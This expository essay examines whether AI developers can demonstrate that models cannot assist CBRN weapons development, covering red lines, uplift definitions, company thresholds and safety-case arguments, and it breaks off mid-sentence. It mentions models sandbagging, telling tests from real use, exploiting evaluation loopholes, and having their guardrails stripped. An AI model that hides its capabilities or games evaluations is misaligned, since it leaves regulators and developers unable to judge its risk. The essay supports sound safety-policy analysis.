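# Whether AI systems can be shown to be incapable of assisting weapons of mass destruction development

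## The weapons, the AI systems and the demand for proof

Governments group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together as weapons of mass destruction. AI became relevant to these weapons in the early 2020s, when companies released language models that could explain chemistry, biology and physics to anyone who asked. In the 2025 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), researchers warned that some AI models could help malicious actors gain critical knowledge for all four classes. Several groups of scientists propose that developers demonstrate, before release, that a system will not give such help. Whether anyone could demonstrate this depends partly on the weapons and the systems, and a good deal on how strictly one interprets the demand.

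### What the weapons require

A chemical weapon uses a toxic substance to injure or kill. A biological weapon uses an organism, such as a bacterium or a virus, or a toxin that an organism produces. Some organisms spread from person to person, so they can cause harm far from where they were released. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while a nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons.

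All four kinds of weapon require knowledge, materials, practical skill and time, in different proportions. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which few states can make and which they guard closely, so a better explanation of the physics is little help to a group that has none. For biological weapons, more of the difficulty is practical skill. Laboratory workers learn much of this skill through practice and by working out why experiments failed, and it is hard to convey in writing.

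Software supplies knowledge most easily. It may also save time and replace some skill by answering questions as they come up, but it hardly helps with obtaining materials. This probably explains why public work on AI and weapons focuses so heavily on biology. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear or radiological ones.

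### The AI systems

Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues define as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. An agent is one of these models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so it can work through a long task with little supervision.

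Researchers train biological design tools on biological data, such as protein sequences and structures, and use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose new ones. A novice can do little with their output, so the worry is that they could extend what a trained person can do. The usual worry about language models is that they could bring an unskilled person closer to a trained person's abilities. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), submitted to a US Senate forum by a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example of each. Researchers had shown that a drug-discovery system could instead propose thousands of highly toxic compounds, and a study with MIT students had found that language models gave detailed advice on pathogens despite safeguards against this.

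The two sorts of system are not fully separate, because an agent can run a design tool for its user. A finding that a language model lacks some ability on its own therefore does not show that it would still lack that ability with access to specialised software.

### Tests, safeguards and thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when testers try to get its best performance. For weapons of mass destruction, the test usually consists of questions or tasks in the relevant science, many of them safe stand-ins for the dangerous work. A low score is weak evidence that a system lacks a capability if the testers made little effort to draw it out. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a leading system may do well at a hard task and fail at a simpler one. Testers therefore cannot safely infer from one failure that a system would fail at everything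 harder.

Red-teaming is less uniform and produces expert opinion more than a score. Developers ask specialists, such as biologists or weapons experts, to look for harmful things a system can be made to do and judge how serious they are.

Safeguards are measures that stop a capable system from helping, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and controlling who gets access. They leave the model's underlying knowledge largely intact. A test in which a model refuses every question doesn't show what it knows, so evaluators who want to measure its capabilities often use a helpful-only model, a version from which the developer has removed the training to refuse.

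Some developers publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Russell told the Senate forum that removing the guardrails from such open-weight models was trivially easy. Three years later, in an interview summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he warned that users could strip out the safeguards and use the models to create biological weapons, and that nobody can contain the software once it is in circulation. He suggested building a security lock into the chips as a remedy. Refusals are therefore very weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, and its safety depends almost entirely on what the model itself can do.

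A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to adding protections. Companies describe these plans in documents called frontier safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. That same year, several companies could not rule out through testing that their models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards and relied on those to justify releasing the models.

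### The red lines

The best-known version of the demand came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those present. All three have won the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science. On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names Russell among the signatories.

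IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws five red lines, against autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, assisting weapon development, serious cyberattacks and deception. The weapons line prohibits systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention. The statement puts the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", and suggests rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do so.

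The wording is milder than later retellings suggest. "Substantially" allows for some help, and a mathematical proof is one of several options. The phrase "will not be crossed" concerns what a system does, so a model with extensive information about weapons would satisfy it by always refusing to help. The signatories did not explicitly ask for inability, which is a stricter standard.

Their line against deception also matters for the weapons line, because it forbids systems that consistently mislead designers or regulators about their ability to cross the other lines. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

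In March 2025, Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council developed the idea further in the Forum's *AI red lines*. They separated unacceptable uses, which are things people do with AI, from unacceptable behaviours, which a system must avoid regardless of what its user requests. They proposed that a good behavioural line is clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. Their nine examples include "No advising on weapons of mass destruction", which they conceded is hard to define clearly.

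They wanted "high-confidence guarantees" of compliance, like those required of high-risk industries such as nuclear energy and aviation. A developer might supply a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. They called formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that software has a stated property, the gold standard, but said other approaches were possible. They also stressed that listing a line did not mean advocating it in regulation. The article therefore includes the weapons line but does not recommend that regulators require formal proof of compliance with it.

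The proposal has since reached the United Nations in a broader and vaguer form. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The call mentions engineered pandemics but does not list the red lines, although eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* gives the development of chemical weapons as an example of what it would prohibit. In September 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk asked for "cast iron guarantees" around the safety of AI in general, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to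 set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Who has to prove it

In his Senate statement, Russell made the plainest case for putting the burden of proof on developers. He wrote that they should rigorously demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, because governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way. He admitted that "safe" is too ill-defined to serve as a requirement, but said regulators could begin by requiring proofs that systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things. His examples, which do not include weapons, were copying themselves, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information and defaming real people. He regarded such proofs as necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

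Russell argued the point at more length in a paper called "Make AI safe or make safe AI?", which a sceptical blogger reproduces in *Red Lines* (2025) with objections inserted between the paragraphs. Russell says companies build a system first and then try to reduce its bad behaviour. Their training makes unacceptable answers rarer, but nobody understands how the system generates its behaviour, so nobody can say with high confidence what it will do next. He concludes that the developer should supply an argument that the system is safe, and that the regulator should probe that argument rather than have to find the fault itself.

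"Proof" here is looser than a mathematical theorem. Nuclear operators must show that the expected time before damage to a reactor's core exceeds a set minimum, and they do this by working through the combinations of component failures that could cause such damage. Suppose each of two tubes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year. The chance of losing both is one in a million if the failures are independent, but it may be close to one in a thousand if a single manufacturing defect could ruin both. The regulator can ask which assumption the operator made and why. Drug makers likewise give statistical error bounds, and a regulator can ask whether results from adults hold for children. Russell values such cases because their assumptions are stated openly, so others can dispute them.

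The comparison is weaker for weapons than for reactors. Core damage is a physical state, whereas the value of a piece of advice depends on who receives it. A safety calculation for an AI system must also account for people who deliberately look for gaps in it, unlike a calculation of when reactor tubes will fail. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that statistical error bounds are not enough because attackers search for inputs that defeat safeguards, so a system has to behave well for essentially every input. That is a harder standard than the one Russell borrowed. The post also shows how easily the meaning of the demand can shift, since its biological-weapons example requires systems "by design to refuse all requests", which concerns refusal rather than inability.

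The blogger's main objection is that inventors got aircraft to fly first and made them safe later, after many deaths, because nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. This is fair as history, but as a policy it relies on accidents being small enough to learn from, which a pandemic would not be. The blogger's doubt about regulators is harder to dismiss. Regulators are short of staff, sometimes rely on the companies they oversee, and might be unable to follow a long proof past the first dozen pages.

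Another worry is that the requirement, if enforced literally, would keep current language models off the market. Some of its supporters accept this. The OECD post says that developers of many such models probably cannot prove compliance and should start over, because the level of safety should follow from what humanity needs rather than from what companies can manage. At a briefing on the Global Call, which *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations* quotes, Russell answered that companies can comply by not building human-level AI until they know how to make it safe.

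*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper from researchers in Berkeley and Canada, proposes a less absolute standard. Developers would still carry the burden of proof, but they would have to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, its internal workings or its training. A regulator could apply this standard to imperfect systems, but would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that tends to be overlooked when people talk about red lines.

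### The question in three parts

The demand that developers show an AI system to be incapable of assisting weapons development contains three terms that its supporters have only partly defined: "assisting", "incapable" and "show". A chemistry textbook and a search engine both assist in some sense, so a definition of "assisting" needs to compare the system's help with what a person could already do, and to specify which person. "Incapable" could describe a model that lacks the knowledge, one that has it but always refuses, or one that would fail today but succeed next year with better tools. "Show" could mean providing a test that the model fails, an expert's judgement, a calculated probability or a theorem, and a regulator would have to say which of these is enough to release a system that millions of people will use.

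## What counts as assisting weapons development

Researchers usually measure an AI system's assistance as uplift, the increase in someone's chance of success that comes from having the system:

uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success without it)

To estimate uplift, one has to specify the actor, the class of weapon, the date and the baseline, which is what the actor could do without the system. One also has to define success, because making a small amount of a toxic substance is much easier than attacking anyone with it. Without these details, nobody can check a developer's claim that a system "gives no uplift".

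### Novices and experts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system raises a novice's chance of making some weapon from 0.1% to 0.5%, and an expert's from 20% to 25%. The novice's chance is now five times as high, a rise of 0.4 percentage points. The expert's is only 1.25 times as high, but that is a rise of 5 points. From the same figures, a developer who reports ratios will say that the system mostly helps novices, while one who reports differences will say that it mostly helps experts.

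The difference is more useful for estimating danger, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. With 1,000 novices and 100 experts, the system adds four successes among the novices and five among the experts. Novices account for more of the extra successes once they outnumber experts by more than 12.5 to one. If experts would build deadlier weapons, one also has to multiply each group's extra successes by the harm per success to get the expected harm.

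Nobody knows how many people would try to develop a weapon of mass destruction, and an AI system might change the number. Someone who thinks a project is hopeless doesn't start it, but might if an AI system made it look feasible. Calculating the system's uplift only for people who have already decided to try would exclude the people it persuades to start.

Probability also leaves out time. An expert who would succeed in three years without help might succeed in two with it, so the police would have a year less to notice. People therefore often count savings in time or skill as uplift too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which covers the models' tests and safeguards, includes a scale on which experts rate uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). A 2 means, among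 other things, that the model "saves expert meaningful time". The scale is practical, but nobody can convert its ratings into changes in the probability of success.

### The choice of baseline

Uplift depends just as much on what the person would have used instead. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the internet but no AI, 3% with existing public AI models, and 3.2% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 2.2 percentage points over having no AI and 0.2 points over the existing models. The 0.2 points reflect its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds when the other models are already public.

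In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind measures dangerous capabilities against a baseline without generative AI. Before releasing a model that has reached a dangerous level, the company also considers other developers' models. It reasons that if those are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

This is sensible for a single release, but it misses small increases that add up across releases. If ten companies in turn each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points, the novice's chance rises from 3% to 5%, though each company can say its own model added little.

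OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline. It compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before the company released ChatGPT. This comparison gets more artificial every year, since few people now do research with 2021 tools, and someone used to AI might do unusually badly without it. A fixed baseline is still better for deciding whether a system can assist weapons development, because a system doesn't become incapable of helping when a competitor releases one that helps equally well.

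### Hard cases

A tool can help with weapons research and still provide zero uplift, because uplift is measured against a baseline that may already include the tool. A search engine helps with weapons research, as it does with any research. Its uplift is zero over a 2021 baseline, which already includes search engines, but would be large compared with a 1990 library.

A language model can also help by translating a technical paper. If the paper is in Russian, the translation adds no information and is no use to a fluent Russian speaker, but it lets someone who can't read Russian use the paper. A test of what the model knows about weapons would miss this kind of help, because the model might fail every question and still translate the paper.

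An AI system can also assist a weapons project with the ordinary work that most laboratory projects involve, such as budgets, emails, statistics and fixing broken equipment. If this work takes up 200 of a project's 1,000 hours and the system halves it, the project takes 10% fewer hours, even though none of the requests mentioned a weapon. To avoid giving this help, the system would have to work out who was asking and why, or refuse such requests from everyone.

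How much an answer helps also depends on who receives it. An expert who is stuck on one step may need only a sentence that a novice wouldn't understand. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes "general information that requires expert interpretation to be actionable" in the lowest of three risk tiers. That placement makes sense if novices are the main worry, but less sense for a group that already has an expert.

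Tests at Anthropic also suggest that the same model can give quite different uplift to different people. Users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Some of the company's science-trained staff found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information. These are observations rather than results from a controlled comparison. For a novice, the uplift could even be negative if a confident wrong answer replaces a correct one from a textbook.

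Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum acknowledged that the line against advising on weapons is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. Intent is harder to deal with than knowledge. A developer can recruit people with different levels of knowledge and measure how much the system helps each group. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question and get the same answer, and the proposed line forbids only help to "malicious actors". No test of the answer alone can show whether it went to the researcher or the attacker.

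### Why zero assistance is unattainable

Any weapons project includes ordinary tasks such as reading, calculating, planning and fixing equipment. A useful general-purpose AI system makes some of these tasks faster or more reliable for some people, and it can't always identify their purpose. Someone with limited time or money who finishes part of the work sooner has a slightly better chance of finishing all of it, or at least finishes earlier. So the system provides some assistance to at least one actor developing at least one weapon.

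A developer can get a model's marginal risk to zero by choosing a baseline that includes public models. An exact copy of a public model has no marginal risk because it adds nothing to what people already have, but it would help a weapons project exactly as much as the original does.

The argument concerns useful general-purpose systems. Some systems, such as chess programs, give no meaningful help with weapons development, but making a language model equally harmless would remove most of the reasons to use it.

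A better objection is that AI help with ordinary tasks is too small to matter. A word processor also saves a weapons project some time, and nobody asks its maker for a safety case. The objection is probably right about most such help, but accepting it means no longer requiring zero assistance and instead judging how much is too much.

Any workable claim that a system can't assist weapons development needs a qualifier such as "substantially". OpenAI seems to accept this. Its lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers models that give "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, or minor help to experts, and it has no tier for models that give no help. The Beijing statement on red lines likewise prohibited only systems that "substantially" increase actors' abilities.

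### How much knowledge matters for each class

How much a system's knowledge helps a weapons project depends on what else the project lacks, so the argument doesn't show that a system helps every actor with every weapon.

As a rough model, suppose a weapons project succeeds only if the group behind it has the necessary knowledge and also obtains everything else it needs, including materials, equipment and practical skill. If the two are independent, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities. Suppose an AI system raises the group's chance of having the knowledge from 10% to 90%. If the group has a 20% chance of obtaining everything else, its chance of success rises from 2% to 18%. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of obtaining everything else, its chance of success rises from one in ten million to nine in ten million. The chance grows ninefold in both cases, but the danger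 changes noticeably only in the first.

Nuclear weapons are close to the one-in-a-million case for almost any non-state group, because fissile material is so hard to get. OpenAI also cites the need for specialised equipment and for extensive, classified information and expertise. The calculation would be different for a state that already had the material, so the conclusion that nuclear uplift is low applies to small groups, not to every actor.

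Radiological weapons need much less physics, so an AI system has less to explain, and obtaining the radioactive material is more of the problem. Much of the chemistry behind chemical weapons is published, but governments control many of the ingredients and the work is dangerous. AI systems could provide the most uplift for biological weapons, because scarce knowledge and skill are a larger part of the difficulty, although written answers convey only some of that skill.

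Government secrecy makes it hard for an AI model to help develop nuclear weapons, and hard to study whether it could. A model trained on public text is less likely to have learned classified information, but outside researchers can't check how close it has come to reproducing it. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its 2025 framework put nuclear and radiological risks among its "Research Categories", which cover capabilities that don't yet meet its criteria for closer tracking. So a lack of published results on a model's nuclear capabilities isn't evidence that the model lacks them.

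### The developers' thresholds

Three leading developers define "substantial" assistance through written capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

According to the September 2026 system card, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background.

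Anthropic defines a model as having CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the primary barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm. For example, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a chemical or biological agent from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

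OpenAI called its two thresholds High and Critical in 2025, and reused their wording for Tiers 2 and 3 of its 2026 governance framework. Google DeepMind's main threshold is "CBRN uplift level 1", and it added a lower "tracked" level in April 2026.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the help must achieve | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential | None in the definition |
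| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replacement of the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Having to recruit a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High (Tier 2) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical (Tier 3) | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous novel threat, or production of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | None in the definition |
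| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | A material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

A model could cross one company's threshold and not another's, even though the thresholds look similar. OpenAI's High threshold requires only that novices can create a known threat, while CB-1 requires that they can also deploy it. Under a literal reading, a model that helped with production but not with any later step would meet the High threshold but not CB-1.

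The companies also describe the people being assisted differently, with Anthropic and OpenAI defining novices by their technical background and Google DeepMind defining its actors by their resources. A biologist with a doctorate and very little money would count toward Google DeepMind's threshold but doesn't fit CB-1's description. A rich group without a scientist might fit CB-1's description but not count toward Google DeepMind's threshold.

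For novel weapons, OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns what an expert could do with the model, while CB-2 concerns whether a team using the model would still need the expert. A model that enabled a leading specialist to make a novel weapon, but could not replace that specialist, would be Critical on OpenAI's definition and fall short of CB-2.

Coverage of the four classes is uneven too. Google DeepMind's wording covers all four, but CB-1 and CB-2 leave out nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI applies its 2026 tiers to CBRN risks in general, but Tiers 2 and 3 mention only biological and chemical threats. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would use biological evaluations as the indicators for the combined biological and chemical category, because biological threats are potentially more severe. A statement that a model is below High may therefore rest on little direct evidence about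 chemistry.

Google DeepMind's threshold is also the closest to the calculation of expected harm, since "additional expected harm" depends on how many people try and how much damage they do. This makes it the most complete of the definitions and possibly the hardest to apply. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it estimated harm using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement. It called the estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical and empirical data.

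### Who sets the level

The definitions use "significantly", "meaningful" and "material" the way the Beijing statement uses "substantially", and none of them attaches a probability to these words. A forum post about the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that it isn't clear whether a model reaches High when it enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat or only when it enables all of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000. Anthropic similarly admits that it is hard to know with full confidence whether a model has passed the CB-1 threshold.

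The scale of harm that counts also varies, even within one company. In 2025 OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A year later, the framework it wrote to comply with Californian and European law included the risk of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

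Developers currently set the threshold for what counts, and they can change it. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". That was the fourth version of its policy since February, and a fifth took effect in July. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI was still using the 2025 wording to assess a new model's cybersecurity capabilities.

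Companies have good reasons to revise a threshold. The first versions were guesses about systems that didn't exist yet, and companies should use what they learn about how attacks might happen. But a company has the most to gain from moving a threshold when its newest model is about to cross it, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a new definition is better or only more convenient for the company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's latest revision, calls it an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

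A regulator could take over part of the decision by requiring developers to specify the date, the user's skills and resources, the weapon and the size of the increase in risk. A complete claim might be that, in 2026, a system raises by less than one percentage point the chance that a person with a biology degree, a year to work and access to the internet but no other AI could make a known biological weapon. Scientists could then argue about whether the claim was true, but they could not settle whether one point was low enough, because that depends on how many people might try, how many could die and what the public would lose if the system stayed off the market.

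## What inherent inability means

The help people get from a particular model may stay below a regulator's limit for several reasons. The model may be unable to give enough help to exceed the limit, or it may be able to but refuse because the developer trained it to. A filter may block the request or the answer. The developer may also have withheld the model or offered it only to approved customers, so the people who would ask have no access.

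Inherent inability means that the model itself lacks the capability to help, and would still lack it if someone removed every refusal, filter and access control. In principle, a tester can check for this by getting an account, switching off the filters, using a helpful-only version of the model and seeing how much help it still gives. A model that deliberately underperforms on such a test (known as sandbagging) still has the ability, so its failure doesn't count as inability.

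A model can fail to help for more than one reason at once. A small model that refuses every question about pathogens may also know almost nothing about them, but nobody could tell this from the refusals.

Inability differs from other safeguards in what can end it. Refusals stop working when someone retrains the model or finds a way around them. A company can change a filter's settings or approve another customer at any time. Inability ends only when the model changes or someone supplies what it lacked.

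### The infant robber

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, the diamond is safe even unguarded. If the robber is an adult, the diamond may still be safe because the robber is in jail or does not steal. They call the three corresponding arguments inability, control and trustworthiness. They also describe a fourth, deference, in which the head of the security service says that the diamond is secure. This assurance may be a reason to believe the diamond is safe, but it doesn't explain why it is safe.

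The jail corresponds to filters and access limits, which the developer imposes on the model from outside. Refusal belongs under trustworthiness, because the model could help and consistently doesn't. An inability argument, illustrated by the infant, is much more demanding. Clymer and colleagues require it to hold in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources, and even if the developer published the weights.

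*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) defines inability more briefly, as being "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A control argument is that the system is not capable of X "given existing safeguards". The paper is about cyberattacks, but the definition can apply to any capability.

Both of these definitions use the words "not capable", which can be confusing because the phrase can also describe a model that has an ability but is prevented from using it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that safeguards on one of its models "block its ability to perform tasks in high-risk domains". Those safeguards stop the model from performing the tasks but don't remove its ability to do them.

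The analogy works less well for assistance because the robber acts alone, while a weapons project has people who do most of the work and want advice on the rest. Clymer and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems could not autonomously develop biological weapons. This could be true of a system that helps people a great deal, just as a bedridden locksmith can't rob a house but can advise a burglar. For a claim about assistance, X has to mean giving more than the agreed amount of uplift, rather than building the weapon.

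### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are a clear case of an AI system being restricted without being inherently incapable. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners, using the same underlying model for both. Fable came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In the more than 95% of sessions where this didn't happen, Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos.

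Testing a model with its safeguards on can make it seem to lack a skill it has. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks when its classifiers were set to block requests. Anthropic described Mythos, which had the same weights but not those safeguards, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

A biologist could also have got different results from the same weights. Opus 4.8 answered most of the biology questions that ordinary users put to Fable, while Anthropic planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. The company also suspended all outside access to both models and later restored it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives.

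Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, though it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This gave the public access to more of the model's existing capabilities. The newer pair described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also shares one underlying model, with safeguards on the public version and an application process for the other.

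The safeguards may work well, but Anthropic does not claim that Fable is unable to help. At the June launch, it said that models of this class pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors.

The arrangement still involves some inability. Handing a biology question to Opus 4.8 protects the public only to the extent that Opus 4.8 can't help as much, or has adequate safeguards of its own. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, says more generally that it expects arguments from safeguards will usually still rely on some claims about inability.

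### The ladder of scope

A model that can't help a novice in a short conversation might help a trained team that has a month and a budget. A claim of inability therefore needs a range of settings, where a setting specifies the user, the prompts, the tools, the computing budget, any further training, the other systems involved and the date. If S is the set of settings that the claim covers, and τ is the largest uplift that the regulator accepts, then the system is unable over S when

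uplift(s) ≤ τ for every setting s in S

One setting with too much uplift refutes the claim, while finding little uplift in a thousand settings supports it but doesn't prove that uplift is low in the others. The claim is also stronger when S, the set of settings it covers, is larger, so a developer can make it easier to defend by leaving settings out without disclosing it.

It is easy to underestimate how much the computing budget matters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting a step right on each independent attempt. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but a user who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Repeated attempts help only a user who can recognise the correct answer, so the same budget may help an expert much more than a novice.

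The range of settings should also include tools and further training. Goemans and colleagues include web browsers, agent software and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) in the most thorough kind of elicitation, because each can greatly improve performance. They say less effort may be enough when the worry is an unsophisticated actor, so the range depends partly on who the claim is about.

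*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers write this range down in a safety case, which should specify the system, whether the developer will release the weights, which later changes the case covers and how long it remains valid. The paper's illustrative case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for additional training with over 10% of the computing used in pre-training, the initial and usually largest stage of training. The example model was pre-trained with 10²⁶ operations, so 10% is 10²⁵ operations. If later improvements exceed these allowances, the developer has to prepare a new case.

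The settings form a rough ladder, on which each rung covers more than the one above it in the table.

| What the developer claims is unable to help | What the claim covers | Release for which it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| This model, as served, today | Requests through the product, with every safeguard on | None, because safeguards could explain the failure |
| The model without safeguards | Answers from what the model already knows, without refusals, filters or access limits | Hardly any, because users can paste in text and copy answers into other programs |
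| The model without safeguards, plus whatever users can add | The best prompts, documents, tools, other systems and computing time that the stated users could get during a stated period | A model that the developer hosts and can withdraw |
| The same, after limited further training | Fine-tuning up to a stated budget as well | A hosted model that customers can fine-tune |
| These weights, however modified | Any change, by anyone, at any later date | An open-weight model |

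A developer that hosts a model can rely on safeguards instead, as Anthropic does with Fable, but then it is no longer arguing from inability. Approved customers who use a model without the relevant safeguards, as some Mythos users do, are already in the settings described in the third row.

Internal use of a model can require a stronger claim of inability than public release does, because a company's own staff may be able to retrain a model that customers can only talk to. The claim should also account for theft, since a thief who copies the weights can do everything that the user of an open-weight model can.

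Taken literally, the bottom row sets a standard that no large neural network could meet. Someone with enough data and computing power could keep training until little of the original model was left, and the resulting system's abilities would come from the new training. A usable version of the claim has to compare effort. It could say that turning these weights into a dangerous system would take about as much work as building one without them. Clymer and colleagues' phrase "any realistic setting" excludes some far-fetched cases, but somebody still has to decide which settings are realistic.

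### A missing fact

Suppose a weapons project needs a fact that a model can supply only by searching the web. Giving the model a search tool removes its inability to supply the fact, so that inability holds on the second rung of the ladder but not on the third.

A developer could respond by disconnecting the model from the internet, which would be a restriction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies limits on network access and tools as "control-based" because they depend on how the developer has set up the system. A user can undo the restriction without teaching the model anything, either by getting the model to run somewhere else or by doing the search and pasting in the result.

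A successful search doesn't count as assistance if the user could have found the fact just as quickly, because the model then adds nothing over a baseline that includes the internet. Its uplift comes from choosing what to search for, judging which pages to trust and working out what the fact means for the project. A model that does these things well may give substantial help even if it stores very few of the relevant facts, while memorised facts may be of little help without these skills.

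As with translation, a model can explain a technical paper that the user supplies even if it could not have produced the contents itself. Developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have to deal with this, since a user may be able to put the knowledge back for one conversation by supplying a document.

Part of the help in this case came from the paper, so the claim should count only documents that the stated user could realistically obtain and would know to choose. A novice who needs an expert to pick the right twenty papers already has expert help. But if the novice has the papers and can't understand them, the model's explanation provides help that the papers alone did not.

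Some systems also keep learning after release. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that can't help with biological weapons at release, but then continues training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps it previously lacked. The original test result no longer describes that system, even though nobody has modified it with bad intentions.

### Two harmless models

Two models could each be unable to help and still help when someone uses them together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this in a simplified setting. Each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set, written cl, contains everything one can reach from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Suppose the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce a forbidden capability f. Then

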